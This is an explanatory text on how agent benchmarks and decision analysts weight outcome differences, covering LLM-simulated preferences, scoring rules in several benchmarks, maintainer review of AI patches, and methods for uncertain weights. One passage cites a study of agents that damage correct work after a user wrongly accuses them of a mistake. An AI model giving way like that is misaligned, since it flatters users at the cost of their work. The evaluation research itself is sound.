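Collecting thousands of human choices is expensive, so some researchers use choices generated by language models instead. The main danger in inferring weights from them is that a model's choices may match people's on which level of each attribute is better but reflect different trade-offs between attributes.

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave language models from 2024 and 2025 the same choices between two patients that people had faced in earlier experiments. In one experiment, patients were young or old, drank rarely or often, and were otherwise healthy or had a history of cancer. People generally favoured the young, but sometimes chose an older patient over a young one who drank heavily and had had cancer. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always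 chose the one who drank less. These models' answers fit a lexicographic ordering, and a weighted sum can reproduce each model's answers only if one attribute has more weight than the others combined.

Each model's choices also varied much less than choices did between people. In a set of 14 choices, people picked the less popular patient 17.3% of the time, but the models did so only 0.2% to 6.2% of the time. One model is expected to vary less than a crowd, but the researchers reply that an organization using a single model would get that model's answers, not the crowd's. The lack of variation is still a serious defect for an evaluator who wants to know how much shop owners differ.

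Boresta and colleagues tested whether a model's choices are stable enough to infer weights from. They told two sizes of the Qwen3.5 model to act as a patient, a physician or an operations manager, and to choose between emergency departments with shorter waits and ones with a minor injuries unit open for fewer hours. They presented every pair in both orders.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
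| Same choice after swapping the order | 19–26% | 29–61% |
| Chose the option that was better on both counts | 7–9 times out of 10 | 10 out of 10 |
| Estimated weight of waiting time | 0.70–1.00 | 0.64–0.75 |
| Widest 95% interval for that weight | 0 to 1 | 0.67 to 1 |

The models mostly picked whichever option came first, so they gave the same answer 75% to 90% of the time when the researchers repeated a question in the same order. An evaluator who checked only this would think the answers were fairly reliable. Including the differences in waiting time and opening hours clearly improved predictions of new choices in only two of the six combinations of model and role. In the other four, the estimated weight comes mostly from the formula.

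Discussion made the simulated stakeholders' priorities match their roles less well. In a separate experiment on clinic appointments, each agent at first stressed the concern that went with its role under all four sets of clinic conditions, which gave 12 differences between roles. After three rounds of discussion with arguments, only one of the 12 was still clear, and three had reversed. Simply averaging the agents' scores preserved all 12.

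Both Qwen models were small enough to run locally and ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off. Stronger models may well be less sensitive to order, but better reasoning would not by itself make a model's trade-offs match those of a particular group of people.

Evidence from other subjects supports this. Hung, Midha and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*, repeated six published choice experiments on politics with five models, giving each model the original participants' demographic details. The models sometimes recovered whether an attribute made people more or less likely to choose an option, but they estimated the size of the effect poorly, and a weight requires that size. They may also have seen the published results in training, so they could do worse on a new subject. According to *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026),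 the description of the respondent explained 2.4 to 3.2 times as much of the variation in two models' answers as in people's. A model told to be "the owner of a small flower shop" may therefore give a stereotyped answer, even though real florists' answers differ from one another.

The best results come from combining models with human data. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) cites a laptop study in which a model's estimates of what people would pay for storage and memory were 64% to 90% of the human figures. But according to a review in *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), untrained models' estimates were often inaccurate or had the wrong sign, and training on human choices about the same kind of product corrected the sign and the rough size.

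Dickerson and colleagues saw a similar improvement. After training on 30 choices from each of 132 people, four models correctly predicted 69% to 77% of the same people's later choices, compared with 54% to 58% before training. A decision tree, which is a much simpler program, reached 78% with the same data. Once an evaluator has collected that many human choices, an ordinary statistical model may be enough, and its weights are easier to inspect.

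A language model can still reduce the number of people needed. In *Synthetic Personalities*, a method that pools simulated and real choices was 25% to 80% more efficient in two choice experiments. In the shop, a model could also test the questions before the owner sees them, for example to find pairs in which one run is better on every attribute.

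## How agent benchmarks weight outcome differences in practice

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Its builders need to score thousands of runs and rarely interview anyone about trade-offs, so the scoring rule determines how much each outcome difference counts. A published rule shows what the builders scored, which may differ from what users wanted.

Most benchmarks score success instead of divergence, so higher is better and the divergence score is 1 minus the success score. The table applies four common types of scoring rule to two runs at the shop. Run A left 10 of the 40 duplicates and took 15 minutes. Run B cleared every duplicate in 10 minutes but lost a genuine customer.

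| Type of rule | A version for the shop | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing match | 1 if everything is as expected, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of checks passed | One check each for duplicates, lost records, stray emails and finishing within half an hour | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Expert points | +6 for clearing all duplicates, +4 for finishing within half an hour, −8 for losing a record, divided by 10 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
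| Multiplied penalties | Share of duplicates cleared, times 0.5 for each lost record | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Small changes to these rules can change the winner. If each duplicate had its own check, there would be 43 checks and run B would win 0.98 to 0.77. Run B would also win under the expert points if the penalty for a lost record were less than 6 points.

Only the share of checks and the expert points are weighted sums. Under the other two rules, the effect of one difference on the score depends on what else went wrong. For example, under an all-or-nothing rule, a lost customer doesn't change the score if the run has already failed for leaving a duplicate.

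### How Agent-Diff scores a state diff

Two benchmarks from 2024 helped establish the practice of scoring agents by the final state they produce. After a simulated conversation with a shop or airline customer, tau-bench compares the database with an annotated goal state. AppWorld runs tests on the final state of simulated everyday apps and also checks for unintended changes.

*Agent-Diff* applies the approach to copies of four office services: Slack, Google Calendar, the file store Box and the project tracker Linear. Each copy keeps its whole state in database tables, and scoring a pair of snapshots has four steps:

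1. The software lists the rows that the agent added, deleted or modified. A modified row has the same identifier as before but different contents.
2. It compares the list with the task's assertions, which are the required changes. Each assertion gives the type of change, the table, conditions on the fields and the number of rows that should match.
3. It disregards changes to fields on an ignore list, such as the time of the last update.
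4. If any other change remains, "the task score is set to zero". Otherwise the agent gets one point for each assertion it satisfied.

In one task, a user has two copies of a file about Argentina's 2001 economic crisis and asks the agent to delete the misfiled copy and tag the other. The task has two assertions, one for the deletion and one for the tag. An agent that forgets the tag gets one point out of two, but an agent that does both and also renames an unrelated file gets none.

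Every change is therefore required, ignored or forbidden, and forbidden is the default. This stops an agent from earning a high score while corrupting other data, but it works only if the task's author has thought of every change the user would welcome. In the shop, copying a missing telephone number into the surviving record would reduce the score to zero unless the author had allowed for it. Language models drafted the tasks and assertions, and human reviewers checked them, but nobody asked users which changes they would mind.

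The number of points also depends on how the task's author divides the work into assertions. If the shop's task has one assertion that expects 40 deletions, run A fails it and scores 0 out of 1. With a separate assertion for each duplicate, run A scores 30 out of 40. Run B scores zero either way, because it deleted a record that no assertion covers. In experiments, people give more weight to objectives that an analyst describes in more detail. Splitting part of a task into more assertions also gives that part more weight, but through arithmetic rather than anyone's judgement.

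The benchmark's overall score is the points earned across all tasks divided by the points available, so a task with ten assertions counts ten times as much as a task with one. The paper's reason is that long tasks would otherwise have too little influence. But the same stray message can lose the agent ten points in one task and one point in another, even if it annoys the recipient equally in both.

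### Two rankings from the same runs

*Agent-Diff* tested nine models, giving each three attempts at every task under each of three conditions. When the models had no documentation for the services, overall scores ranged from 38.0 for Llama 4 Scout to 88.1 for DeepSeek-v3.2. The paper also reports a pass rate, the share of runs that satisfied every assertion and made no forbidden change.

The two measures order some models differently. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 74.9 and Gemini 3 Flash 73.8, a difference well within the margin of error, but Gemini passed 67% of the time and Grok 52%. Gemini ranked sixth of nine by score and third by pass rate. The score may be more useful to someone who can easily finish a half-done job, but the pass rate is more useful to someone who has to redo anything incomplete.

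The choice of measure also affects conclusions about what helps agents. Giving the models documentation for the relevant service raised the average pass rate by 7.0 percentage points, with a posterior probability of almost 1 that the effect was positive. The score rose by only 2.4 points, and the probability of a positive effect was 0.73. The paper suggests that documentation mainly helped agents finish simpler tasks, which carry little weight in the score.

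### Exact matches with an expected database

Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes ThinkingBox-Bench, a set of 507 customer-service and office tasks. In one task, a traveller asks for a quiet hotel room. When the agent finishes, the request should appear on the booking, and the support ticket should be marked as solved with the correct resolution.

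The test computes a hash, a short code derived from the contents of the database, and compares it with the hash of the expected database. In practice the codes match only if the contents are identical. A language model separately answers narrow questions about the agent's reply, such as whether the agent told the traveller that the quiet room was subject to availability. The task passes only if every check succeeds.

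A hash can show that two databases differ, but not by how much. A run gets zero whether the booking is missing the request or the agent cancelled it by mistake. Microsoft sorted the failed runs by main cause. On average, 12.1% made a wrong change, 2.5% never attempted the required one, and 7.9% failed because of the reply. The other 77.5% involved a tool error or failed lookup from which the agent did not recover. That category describes how the run went wrong, not the state it left behind, so the figures don't measure how much damage the failures did.

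Microsoft ran each of 12 models 20 times on every task, which allows three summaries of the same runs:

| Model | Average success | At least one success in 20 | All 20 successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 25.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.9% | 70.0% | 13.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 37.7% | 84.2% | 3.2% |

Newer models have since replaced these, but the comparison shows that the choice of summary also weights failures. The average gives every failure the same weight. In the last column, one failure in 20 counts the same as 20 failures. That might suit a shop owner who leaves the agent unattended and would stop trusting it after a single mistake. An owner who checks each result and can restart from a saved copy might care more about the middle column, where Kimi beats Opus.

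CRMAgentBench, a Salesforce benchmark for agents that manage customer accounts, extends the all-or-nothing rule to the agent's actions. Banerjee writes in *How to Evaluate Production AI Agents*, "A task succeeds only if every required assertion passes." The assertions cover which tools the agent used, with what inputs and in what order, as well as the final state. In one task, the agent must look up the return on a marketing campaign without being given the campaign's identifier. The test checks that the agent found the identifier first, so a lucky guess fails. The strongest model passed 96% of the easy tasks and 66% of the hard ones.

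Hard limits are defensible for deciding whether to accept a single run, but a rule that makes every requirement a hard limit penalizes a forbidden lookup that changed nothing as heavily as altering another customer's record.

### What the final state leaves out

Microsoft advises against prescribing the agent's steps, because a valid solution may differ, for example by reading the support ticket before the booking. But a correct final state can hide mistakes. An agent might transfer money to the wrong account and then back. The final balances would be right, but a network failure between the two transfers would have left the money in the wrong account.

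*CORE* (Michelakis, Hadjiyiannis and Stamoulis, 2025) scores the whole sequence of actions. Each task has a diagram of the actions permitted at every point and a list of acceptable paths. Path correctness depends on how many insertions, deletions or replacements it takes to turn the agent's path into the closest acceptable one, and a perfect match scores 1.

One study tested eight language models, most of them small, in simulated settings such as a farm robot, a smart home and an office that enforces legal policies. In the legal setting, every final state passed an existing benchmark's check, but average path correctness was only 0.41. In web browsing, every final state also passed, but average path correctness was 0.45. In one legal task, the user wanted the agent to enforce a rule against fraud if the terms of service contained it. The agent enforced the rule without reading the terms,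 so the final state was right only because the terms happened to contain the rule.

A path correctness of 0.41 does not mean that the agents did a lot of harm. Any action with a wrong input counts as a complete mismatch, however trivial the error. Another of their measures, prefix criticality, concerns only "harmful" actions, meaning actions the diagram does not permit at that point. It gives earlier ones more weight because their effects can spread:

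score = 1 − (sum of βᵏ over the harmful steps) / (sum of βᵏ over all steps)

Here k is the number of steps already taken and β is a number between 0 and 1. If β is 0.5, each step counts half as much as the one before. In a ten-step run, a harmful first step lowers the score by 0.50 and a harmful last step lowers it by 0.001. An agent that made a pointless but harmless call at the start would therefore score far worse than one that wiped the customer table at the end.

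The score also depends on the value of β. Michelakis and colleagues report a score of 0.571 for an agent that sent the same urgent message three times, with β set to 0.5. The score would be 0.762 with the β of 0.25 that they use in another example. They don't derive either β value from anyone's judgement of how bad the extra messages were.

Some tasks have no final state to check. *Beyond Perfect APIs* (2026) gives the example of a request to look up the weather, which changes nothing in the database. In other tasks, an agent can reach the correct answer using improper evidence. *GroundEval* (2026) describes an agent that answers a question about 5 March using a document from 12 March. It scores the correctness of the answer and the validity of the path separately, so readers can see both scores before anyone decides how to combine them.

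An evaluator can instead score the consequences of the final state. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studies agents that damage correct work after a user wrongly accuses them of a mistake. It replays a fixed list of later events on the final state and defines harm as the share of those events that fail. For the shop, the evaluator could replay the next day's orders and count how many fail because a customer's record is missing. Thirty deleted order lines would then matter only if a later event depended on them. This method still uses weights, because every event on the list counts equally, but a shop owner would find it easier to judge whether a list of ordinary business events is realistic than to judge a list of database fields.

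### Points set by experts

HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark, scores written answers to about 5,000 health conversations. Each conversation has a rubric, a list of criteria with points. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes points from −10 to +10, with negative points for misinformation or harmful suggestions. An answer's score is the total for the criteria it meets, divided by the sum of the rubric's positive points. Evaluators can apply the same rule to the state an agent leaves behind.

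According to *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026), physicians wrote the criteria for each case. OpenAI has said that the points reflect the physicians' judgements of importance. Importance is less ambiguous here than it would be for leftover duplicates, because a yes-or-no criterion can change only between met and unmet. The point scale is more restrictive, since a physician who gives a minor detail 1 point can make a fatal recommendation count at most ten times as much.

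The version in *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* also raises negative scores to zero. Suppose a rubric has 10 positive points, and an answer earns 4 of them but loses 8 for a harmful suggestion. Its total of −4 becomes zero, and a second harmful suggestion would not lower the score further. An evaluator who averages the scores first and then raises a negative average to zero would keep the difference between the two answers.

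*EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), which tests how well agents summarize medical research, deducts 6 points for a fabricated citation and awards 5 for getting both the direction and the size of a treatment's effect right. This makes its main trade-off explicit enough for a physician to dispute. The weights are still the author's own draft, and physicians are reviewing the rubrics.

These rubrics have 10 to 12 positive points, depending partly on whether the research summary reports a harm. Dividing the total by the positive points, as HealthBench does, would make one fabricated citation lower the score by 0.60 in some items and 0.50 in others, which is an unintended difference.

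PaperBench, another OpenAI benchmark, tests whether agents can replicate 20 AI research papers. Each paper has a tree-shaped rubric that divides its main results into smaller and smaller requirements, with 8,316 at the lowest level across all 20 papers. *PaperBench* (2025) defines a weight as "the importance of that contribution relative to its siblings", meaning the other parts of the same branch, and distinguishes it from difficulty.

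A requirement's share of the total is the product of the shares along its branch. If an experiment has half of the paper's weight and a chart has a fifth of the experiment's weight, the chart counts for a tenth of the total. It still counts for a tenth if it is split into three requirements. This is an advantage over counting checks, although the people who assign the weights may still favour the more detailed branches.

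One of each paper's original authors helped write its rubric, which took several weeks. An author knows best which results the paper depends on, but someone who wants to reuse only one of the paper's methods would weight the requirements differently.

### Multiplied penalties

The best-known rule that multiplies penalties comes from the CARLA leaderboard, a contest for programs that drive a simulated car. The original driving score is the share of the route completed, multiplied by a factor for every infraction. The organisers chose factors of 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian and 0.7 for running a red light.

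Because the penalties are multiplied, each further infraction lowers the score by less. On a completed route, hitting one pedestrian lowers the score from 1 to 0.5, and hitting a second lowers it from 0.5 to 0.25. The second collision therefore counts half as much as the first, which would be hard to justify because it is just as serious.

Multiplying the penalty factors can also reward a car for stopping early. On a ten-kilometre route, a car that runs one red light per kilometre scores 0.7¹⁰, or 0.03, if it finishes, and 0.3 × 0.7³, or 0.10, if it stops after three kilometres. Version 2.1 of the leaderboard replaced the product of factors with 1 / (1 + the sum of the penalties). With a penalty of 0.4 per red light, which has about the same effect as the old factor of 0.7 for a single infraction, finishing scores 0.20 and stopping early scores 0.14.

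For the shop, multiplying scores understates the combined damage. The owner rated the damage at 0.1 for the lost record alone, 0.2 for the deleted backup alone and 1.0 for both. Factors of 0.9 and 0.8 reproduce the separate ratings, but their product is 0.72, which puts the combined damage at only 0.28, less than the 0.30 from adding the two ratings. Multiplication suits problems that partly overlap, but it is unsuitable when problems make each other worse.

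### Acceptance by a human reviewer

A person can also judge the whole result without dividing it into parts. In open-source software, the maintainer of a project decides whether to merge a proposed change into the main version. The maintainer considers everything they notice about the change, so nobody has to specify weights.

FrontierCode, a coding benchmark from the company Cognition, uses a rubric to try to predict whether a project's maintainers would merge a change. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Introducing FrontierCode* that maintainers wrote the tasks for projects they look after, spending over 40 hours on each task. The maintainers weighted the criteria and divided them into "blockers", which a change must meet before they would merge it, and less serious ones such as readability. A solution that fails a blocker gets zero, and any other solution gets the weighted total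 of the criteria it meets.

This combines hard limits ("blockers") with a weighted sum, and the person who would make the decision sets both. One task, which asks for a new function to print all warnings, shows how specific the blockers can be. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the other lines directly. The program's output was the same, but the solution failed a blocker because a later change to the function might send the lines to different places.

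Each task's author must also write four solutions with scores spread between 0 and 100%, to check that the rubric distinguishes between them. Comparing scores with whole solutions is a sensible check on the weights, but it would be stronger if a second maintainer ranked the solutions without seeing the rubric.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0*, released in October 2026, has 43% more blockers. Some cover requirements that the instructions leave out. For example, an agent that fixes a bug should also fix it in similar code nearby. Claude Opus 5.5, the highest-scoring model compared, fell from 54.6% on version 1.1 to 45.5% on version 2.0, and Muse Wonder 1.0 fell from 47.0% to 24.3%. The new tasks also require larger changes, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes from the additional blockers.

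### Agreement between automatic scores and people

FrontierCode still scores models' solutions automatically, without review by a maintainer. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers from three projects to review 296 changes written by AI agents. The agents had written them for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that scores solutions to real software problems by running tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

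To measure how strict the maintainers were, METR also showed them 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of these. METR therefore divided the merge rates for AI-written changes by 0.68, so a raw rate of 34% became 50%. On average, the automatic pass rate was 35 percentage points higher than the merge rate before this adjustment and 24 points higher after it.

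Maintainers rejected some solutions for poor code quality, some for breaking other code and some for not solving the problem. The tests gave code quality no weight. They were supposed to cover the other two problems but measured them incompletely, which better weights would not fix. The tests mostly erred by passing solutions that maintainers rejected. In a small sample of solutions that had failed the tests, maintainers found valid ones for only one of 27 problems.

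The 68% figure also shows that human acceptance is an imperfect standard. The maintainers rated the human-written changes about 90% ready on average, yet rejected nearly a third of them. A yes-or-no decision exaggerates small differences near the threshold, as an all-or-nothing score does. When METR instead counted every solution that was more than 80% ready, the AI's adjusted results were still about half of the automatic ones, so the threshold alone doesn't explain the gap.

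With only 47 human-written changes, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be between about 54% and 80%, and METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. The reviewers also couldn't run the projects' usual checks, and the agents had no chance to respond to feedback. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may differ today.

HealthBench has a larger comparison with people, but on the narrower question of whether an answer meets particular criteria. Physicians labeled the answers, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports agreement with those labels on a scale where 1 is perfect: 0.71 for GPT-4.1 as the judge, 0.65 for the average physician and 0.62 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The best AI judge therefore applied the criteria at least as consistently as a typical physician.

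That result does not show whether the criteria have the right points. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) notes that the physicians gave only yes-or-no labels. No physician judged the same case twice, so the data cannot separate lasting differences of opinion from answers that would change on another day, as people's answers did in the kidney experiments.

Dividing a judgement into parts can bring automatic scores closer to human ones. *RubricsTree* (2026) tested how closely two ways of scoring health assistants agreed with a panel of six experts. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, overall scores based on general principles reached 0.29 and a tree of yes-or-no questions reached 0.88. The tree is the paper's own method, but the difference is large and plausible, since a language model can probably answer "did the reply mention the side effect?" more reliably than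 "how good is this reply?"

The choice of judge can affect the score. *Autorubric* (2026) had two language models judge the same 2,793 pairs of criteria and answers, and they disagreed on 600. In 75% of the disagreements, Gemini 3 Flash accepted the answer and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected it, so switching judges would shift scores in one direction. Agreement was lowest on the criteria with the least weight, which limits the effect on the total score.

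### Where the weights came from

| Benchmark | Who set the weights | What each weight covers | Independence tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Agent-Diff* | Nobody; they follow from the number of assertions | A required change, made or not | No |
| ThinkingBox-Bench and CRMAgentBench | Nobody; any failure costs everything | A check, passed or failed | No |
| CORE | The researchers, through their formulas and settings | A permitted or harmful action | No |
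| HealthBench | Physicians | A criterion, met or not | No |
| PaperBench | The rubric's writers, with an author of the paper | A requirement relative to its siblings | No |
| CARLA | The organisers | One infraction | No |
| FrontierCode | Maintainers of the projects | A criterion, met or not | No |

Only HealthBench, PaperBench and FrontierCode obtained weights from experts, and none of them used swing or trade-off questions. FrontierCode comes closest to asking the right people, because it asked maintainers, who decide what to merge in their own projects. HealthBench asked physicians but not patients, who bear the consequences of bad advice.

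A decision analyst would state the range of possible outcomes for each criterion, but none of the benchmarks does. Yes-or-no checks avoid much of this problem, but they hide differences in amount. A check for "no stray emails" fails whether the agent sends one or 200. The benchmarks also don't test whether their criteria are independent, which matters most for those that use weighted sums.

### The case for simple rules

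Simple scoring rules can be more reproducible than elicited value functions. Two laboratories that apply *Agent-Diff*'s rule to the same state diff will get the same score, without needing an interviewer or a language model as judge. Elicited weights vary with the elicitation method and sometimes from day to day, so even careful interviewers could rank the same agents differently.

A simple all-or-nothing rule is also harder to adjust after the results are in, because it has no point values to change. In the shop's rubric, by contrast, run B wins if the penalty for a lost record is 5 points and run A wins if it is 7, and an evaluator who prefers one agent could find a reason for either number. An all-or-nothing rule still leaves some choices open, such as which fields to ignore and whether to report the score or the pass rate, so builders of any benchmark should publish these choices before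 testing. Publishing elicited weights in advance would give similar protection.

For some purposes the weights hardly matter. A developer can use a pass rate to find out whether a new model completes more tasks than the old one, especially if nearly every failure means starting the task again. But a pass rate is inadequate for choosing between agents that fail in different ways.

Benchmark builders can keep a simple rule for the main ranking and also publish the state diff for every run. The shop's owner could then see that one agent leaves duplicates and another loses customers, and apply different weights without rerunning either agent. A hash or a single pass mark does not allow this because neither shows what went wrong.

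## Scoring agents when the weights are uncertain

Elicited weights change with the wording of the questions and sometimes from one day to the next, so the shop owner's swing scores of 100, 40, 40 and 20 are only estimates. An error in them matters if it changes which run, or which agent, scores higher. An evaluator can often rule out such a change without finding the exact weights.

### Switch points

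Let L, D, E and T be the swing scores for lost records, duplicates, stray emails and waiting. Run A left ten of the 40 duplicates and took five minutes longer than run B, which lost one of the five records at risk. Run A has the lower divergence score when:

0.2L > 0.25D + 0.083T

With the owner's scores, the left side is 20 and the right side is about 11.7. E does not appear because neither run sent any emails by mistake. Changing E changes the total that both scores are divided by, so both scores rise or fall in the same proportion.

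The switch point of a swing score is the level at which the other run takes the lead while the remaining scores stay fixed.

| Attribute | Owner's score | Run A is better |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine records lost | 100 | above 58 |
| Duplicates left | 40 | below 73 |
| Emails sent by mistake | 40 | at any score |
| Minutes the user waits | 20 | below 120 |

Each of these margins assumes that only one score is wrong. If lost records score 70 and duplicates score 60, each score is still on the safe side of its own switch point, but run B wins because the left side of the formula is 14 and the right side is 16.7. A joint test changes every score by the same percentage, each in the direction that is worse for run A. Run A stays ahead as long as no score is off by more than about 26%.

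The choice of elicitation method alone could cause an error of that size. If waiting has half the weight of duplicates, run A wins when lost records have at least 1.46 times the weight of duplicates. In Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen's experiment with jobs, the average ratio between the top two weights was above 1.46 for some methods and below it for others.

The same test should also vary the value functions. If the first lost record accounts for 15% of the damage from losing all five, rather than the 20% that a straight line would give, the switch point for lost records rises from 58 to 78.

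### Ranges instead of exact weights

An owner who hesitates to give exact scores may be willing to give ranges. Suppose lost records stay at 100 as the reference, and the owner gives 30 to 60 for duplicates, 20 to 80 for emails and 10 to 30 for waiting. Each range becomes a pair of constraints, such as 0.3w_L ≤ w_D ≤ 0.6w_L, where w_L and w_D are the weights of lost records and duplicates. These constraints, along with the rule that the weights sum to 1, define W, the set of permitted weights.

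Run A dominates run B if it is at least as good under every set of weights in W, and better under at least one. To check, a linear program finds the smallest value of this difference:

minimum over w in W of the sum of wᵢ × [vᵢ(A) − vᵢ(B)]

A dominates if the smallest difference between its score and the other run's is above zero. Here the smallest difference is 0.009, which occurs when the weights on duplicates, emails and waiting are all at the top of their ranges, and the largest is 0.073. The evaluator can therefore report that A is better by an amount in this range, and needs no further answers to rank the two runs.

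Comparing the runs' separate score ranges would have missed this. Over the same weights, A scores between 0.045 and 0.107 and B between 0.087 and 0.139, so the ranges overlap. But A's highest score requires a low weight on emails and B's lowest requires a high one, so no single owner's weights can produce both.

Troffaes and Sahlin derive such constraints from the gambles they use to interpret swing scores. Suppose the owner would not trade clearing every duplicate for a 30% chance of saving all the records, but would trade it for a 60% chance. Then the weight of duplicates is between 0.3 and 0.6 times the weight of lost records. Troffaes and Sahlin prove that if the interviewer chooses suitable outcomes, such answers never contradict one another, so at least one set of weights always fits.

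Their example of the invasive species in a water system compares six options, using made-up probabilities of success. The five attributes include impact on other wildlife, how long the impacts last, and cost. Based on the answers, the weight of wildlife impact is between 0.36 and 0.43, and the weight of cost is between 0.04 and 0.08.

| Option | Chance of success | Lowest utility | Highest utility |
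|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0% | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Mechanical removal | 5–25% | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Drain, remove by hand | 30–50% | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| Drain, dredge and sieve | 40–70% | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| Drain, use a biocide | 100% | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Drain, raise the pH, remove by hand | 70–80% | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Dredging's lowest utility is 0.38, which is higher than the highest utility of every option except mechanical removal, so the other four options can be ruled out. Comparing the remaining two under the same weights does not settle which is better. If mechanical removal has a 25% chance of success and dredging has 40%, mechanical removal scores higher under some permitted weights. But at the midpoints of their ranges, 15% for mechanical removal and 55% for dredging, dredging scores higher under all permitted weights. Better estimates of the chances of success would therefore help more than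 further questions about values.

With three or more options, an evaluator can also test for potential optimality, an idea that Gordon Hazen developed in the 1980s. An option is potentially optimal if at least one set of permitted weights makes it the best, or equal best, of all. A linear program can search for such weights, one option at a time. Suppose three runs differ only in duplicates and waiting:

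- The first leaves no duplicates and takes 30 minutes.
- The second leaves 20 duplicates and takes no time.
- The third leaves 12 duplicates and takes 18 minutes.

The owner can discard the third run, even though neither of the first two dominates it, because it is never the best choice. If w is the weight of duplicates and 1 − w the weight of waiting, the three runs score 0.5(1 − w), 0.5w and 0.3, where lower is better. Whatever w is, one of the first two runs scores 0.25 or less.

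### When only the rank order is known

Some owners will only rank the swings. Suppose the shop's owner, pressed to break the tie, ranks lost records first, duplicates second, emails third and waiting last. The weights that fit this ranking have four extreme cases, or corners: all the weight on the first attribute, equal weight on the first two, equal weight on the first three, and equal weight on all four. A weighted sum always reaches its minimum and maximum at corners, so checking these four is enough. Run A wins at the first corner and run B wins at the other three, so the ranking alone does not settle the comparison.

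Several formulas turn a rank order into a single set of weights. For n attributes, the rank-order centroid gives the attribute in position i the average of all the weights it could have:

wᵢ = (1/n) × (1/i + 1/(i + 1) + … + 1/n)

For the shop this gives 0.521, 0.271, 0.146 and 0.063. The rank-sum formula makes the weights proportional to 4, 3, 2 and 1. The sum-reciprocal formula adds 1/i to (n + 1 − i)/n for the attribute ranked i out of n, then rescales the results to sum to 1.

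Other rules use the whole permitted set. As Sarabando and Dias (2009), in *Simple procedures of choice in multicriteria problems without precise information*, explain, maximin judges each option by its worst case, and the central-values rule by the midpoint of its possible values. Minimax regret looks at how much the owner could lose by choosing an option when another would have been better:

regret of a = maximum over w in W, and over every option x, of V(x) − V(a)

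The rule picks the option with the smallest regret. The table shows the results of applying all these rules to the two runs. The last row gives regrets and the other rows give divergence scores. Lower is better for both.

| Rule | Run A | Run B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.125 | 0.092 | B |
| Rank sum | 0.100 | 0.097 | B |
| Sum reciprocal | 0.095 | 0.105 | A |
| Rank-order centroid | 0.083 | 0.115 | A |
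| Maximin | 0.125 | 0.200 | A |
| Central values | 0.063 | 0.133 | A |
| Minimax regret | 0.033 | 0.200 | A |

Minimax regret suits an owner who wants to limit the possible loss from a wrong choice. Run B could be 0.2 worse than A, while A could be at most 0.033 worse than B, so the rule selects A. This result depends on the ranking the owner has already revealed. Without it, A's regret would be 0.25 and B's 0.2, so the rule would select B. Adding a third option can also reverse the order of the first two, because regret compares each option with the best one available.

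### Sampling the weights

A computer can also draw thousands of sets of weights from those permitted and count how often each option ranks first. *SMAA* (Lahdelma, Hokkanen and Salminen, 1998) introduced this approach, called stochastic multiobjective acceptability analysis. An option's acceptability index is the share of permitted weights that make it the best. Its central weight vector is the average of those weights, which describes the typical preferences of a person who should choose it. *SMAA-2* extended the analysis from first place to every rank.

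For two options a and b, the pairwise winning index is the share of weights under which a beats b. *Inducing a probability distribution in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis* (2023) gives the formula:

p(a, b) = ∫ f(w) dw, over all w for which V(a) > V(b)

Here f is the probability density of the weights. If the evaluator knows nothing about the shop owner and treats all sets of weights as equally likely, run A wins 31% of the time. The central weights for A are 0.46 on lost records, 0.25 on emails, 0.18 on waiting and 0.11 on duplicates. For B they are 0.15, 0.25, 0.28 and 0.31, in the same order. An owner who finds the interview difficult could instead choose which of these two profiles is closer to their own priorities.

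The percentages depend heavily on f. If the evaluator knows the owner's ranking and draws uniformly from all the weights that fit it, Run A wins 70% of the time. Suppose another evaluator with the same ranking gives lost records 100 points, draws three scores uniformly between 0 and 100, and assigns them to the other attributes in order of rank. Run A then wins 38% of the time. The results differ because the first procedure tends to give the top attribute a larger share of the weight, though both procedures seem neutral. Unless f represents real evidence about the owner, the winning index is therefore not the probability that the owner prefers Run A.

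Sampling is more useful for a long list of options. *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices* (2024) applies it to country rankings, giving each country a probability of holding each position instead of one fixed rank. A benchmark could do the same for agents. An agent that comes first under almost any plausible f has a secure lead, but a benchmark should not publish a single rank for an agent that ranges from second to ninth.

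### How often simplified weights pick the best option

Researchers test simplified weights by simulation, because nobody can observe a person's true weights. Danielson and Ekenberg (2016), in *A Robustness Study of State-of-the-Art Surrogate Weights for MCDM*, describe the standard procedure:

1. Draw a random set of weights and treat it as the truth.
2. Draw random values for every option on every attribute.
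3. Find the best option with the true weights, and again with simplified weights based only on their rank order.
4. Record a hit if the two choices match, and repeat thousands of times.

*Efficient Weight Ranking in Multi-Criteria Decision Support Systems* (Lakmayer and Danielson, 2025) reports the hit rates below. Each range covers different ways of drawing the true weights.

| Attributes and options | Equal weights | Rank-order centroid | Random choice |
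|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of each | 65.7–71.7% | 90.0–90.7% | 33.3% |
| 6 of each | 53.9–62.5% | 82.5–84.3% | 16.7% |
| 9 of each | 47.0–59.1% | 78.6–82.6% | 11.1% |

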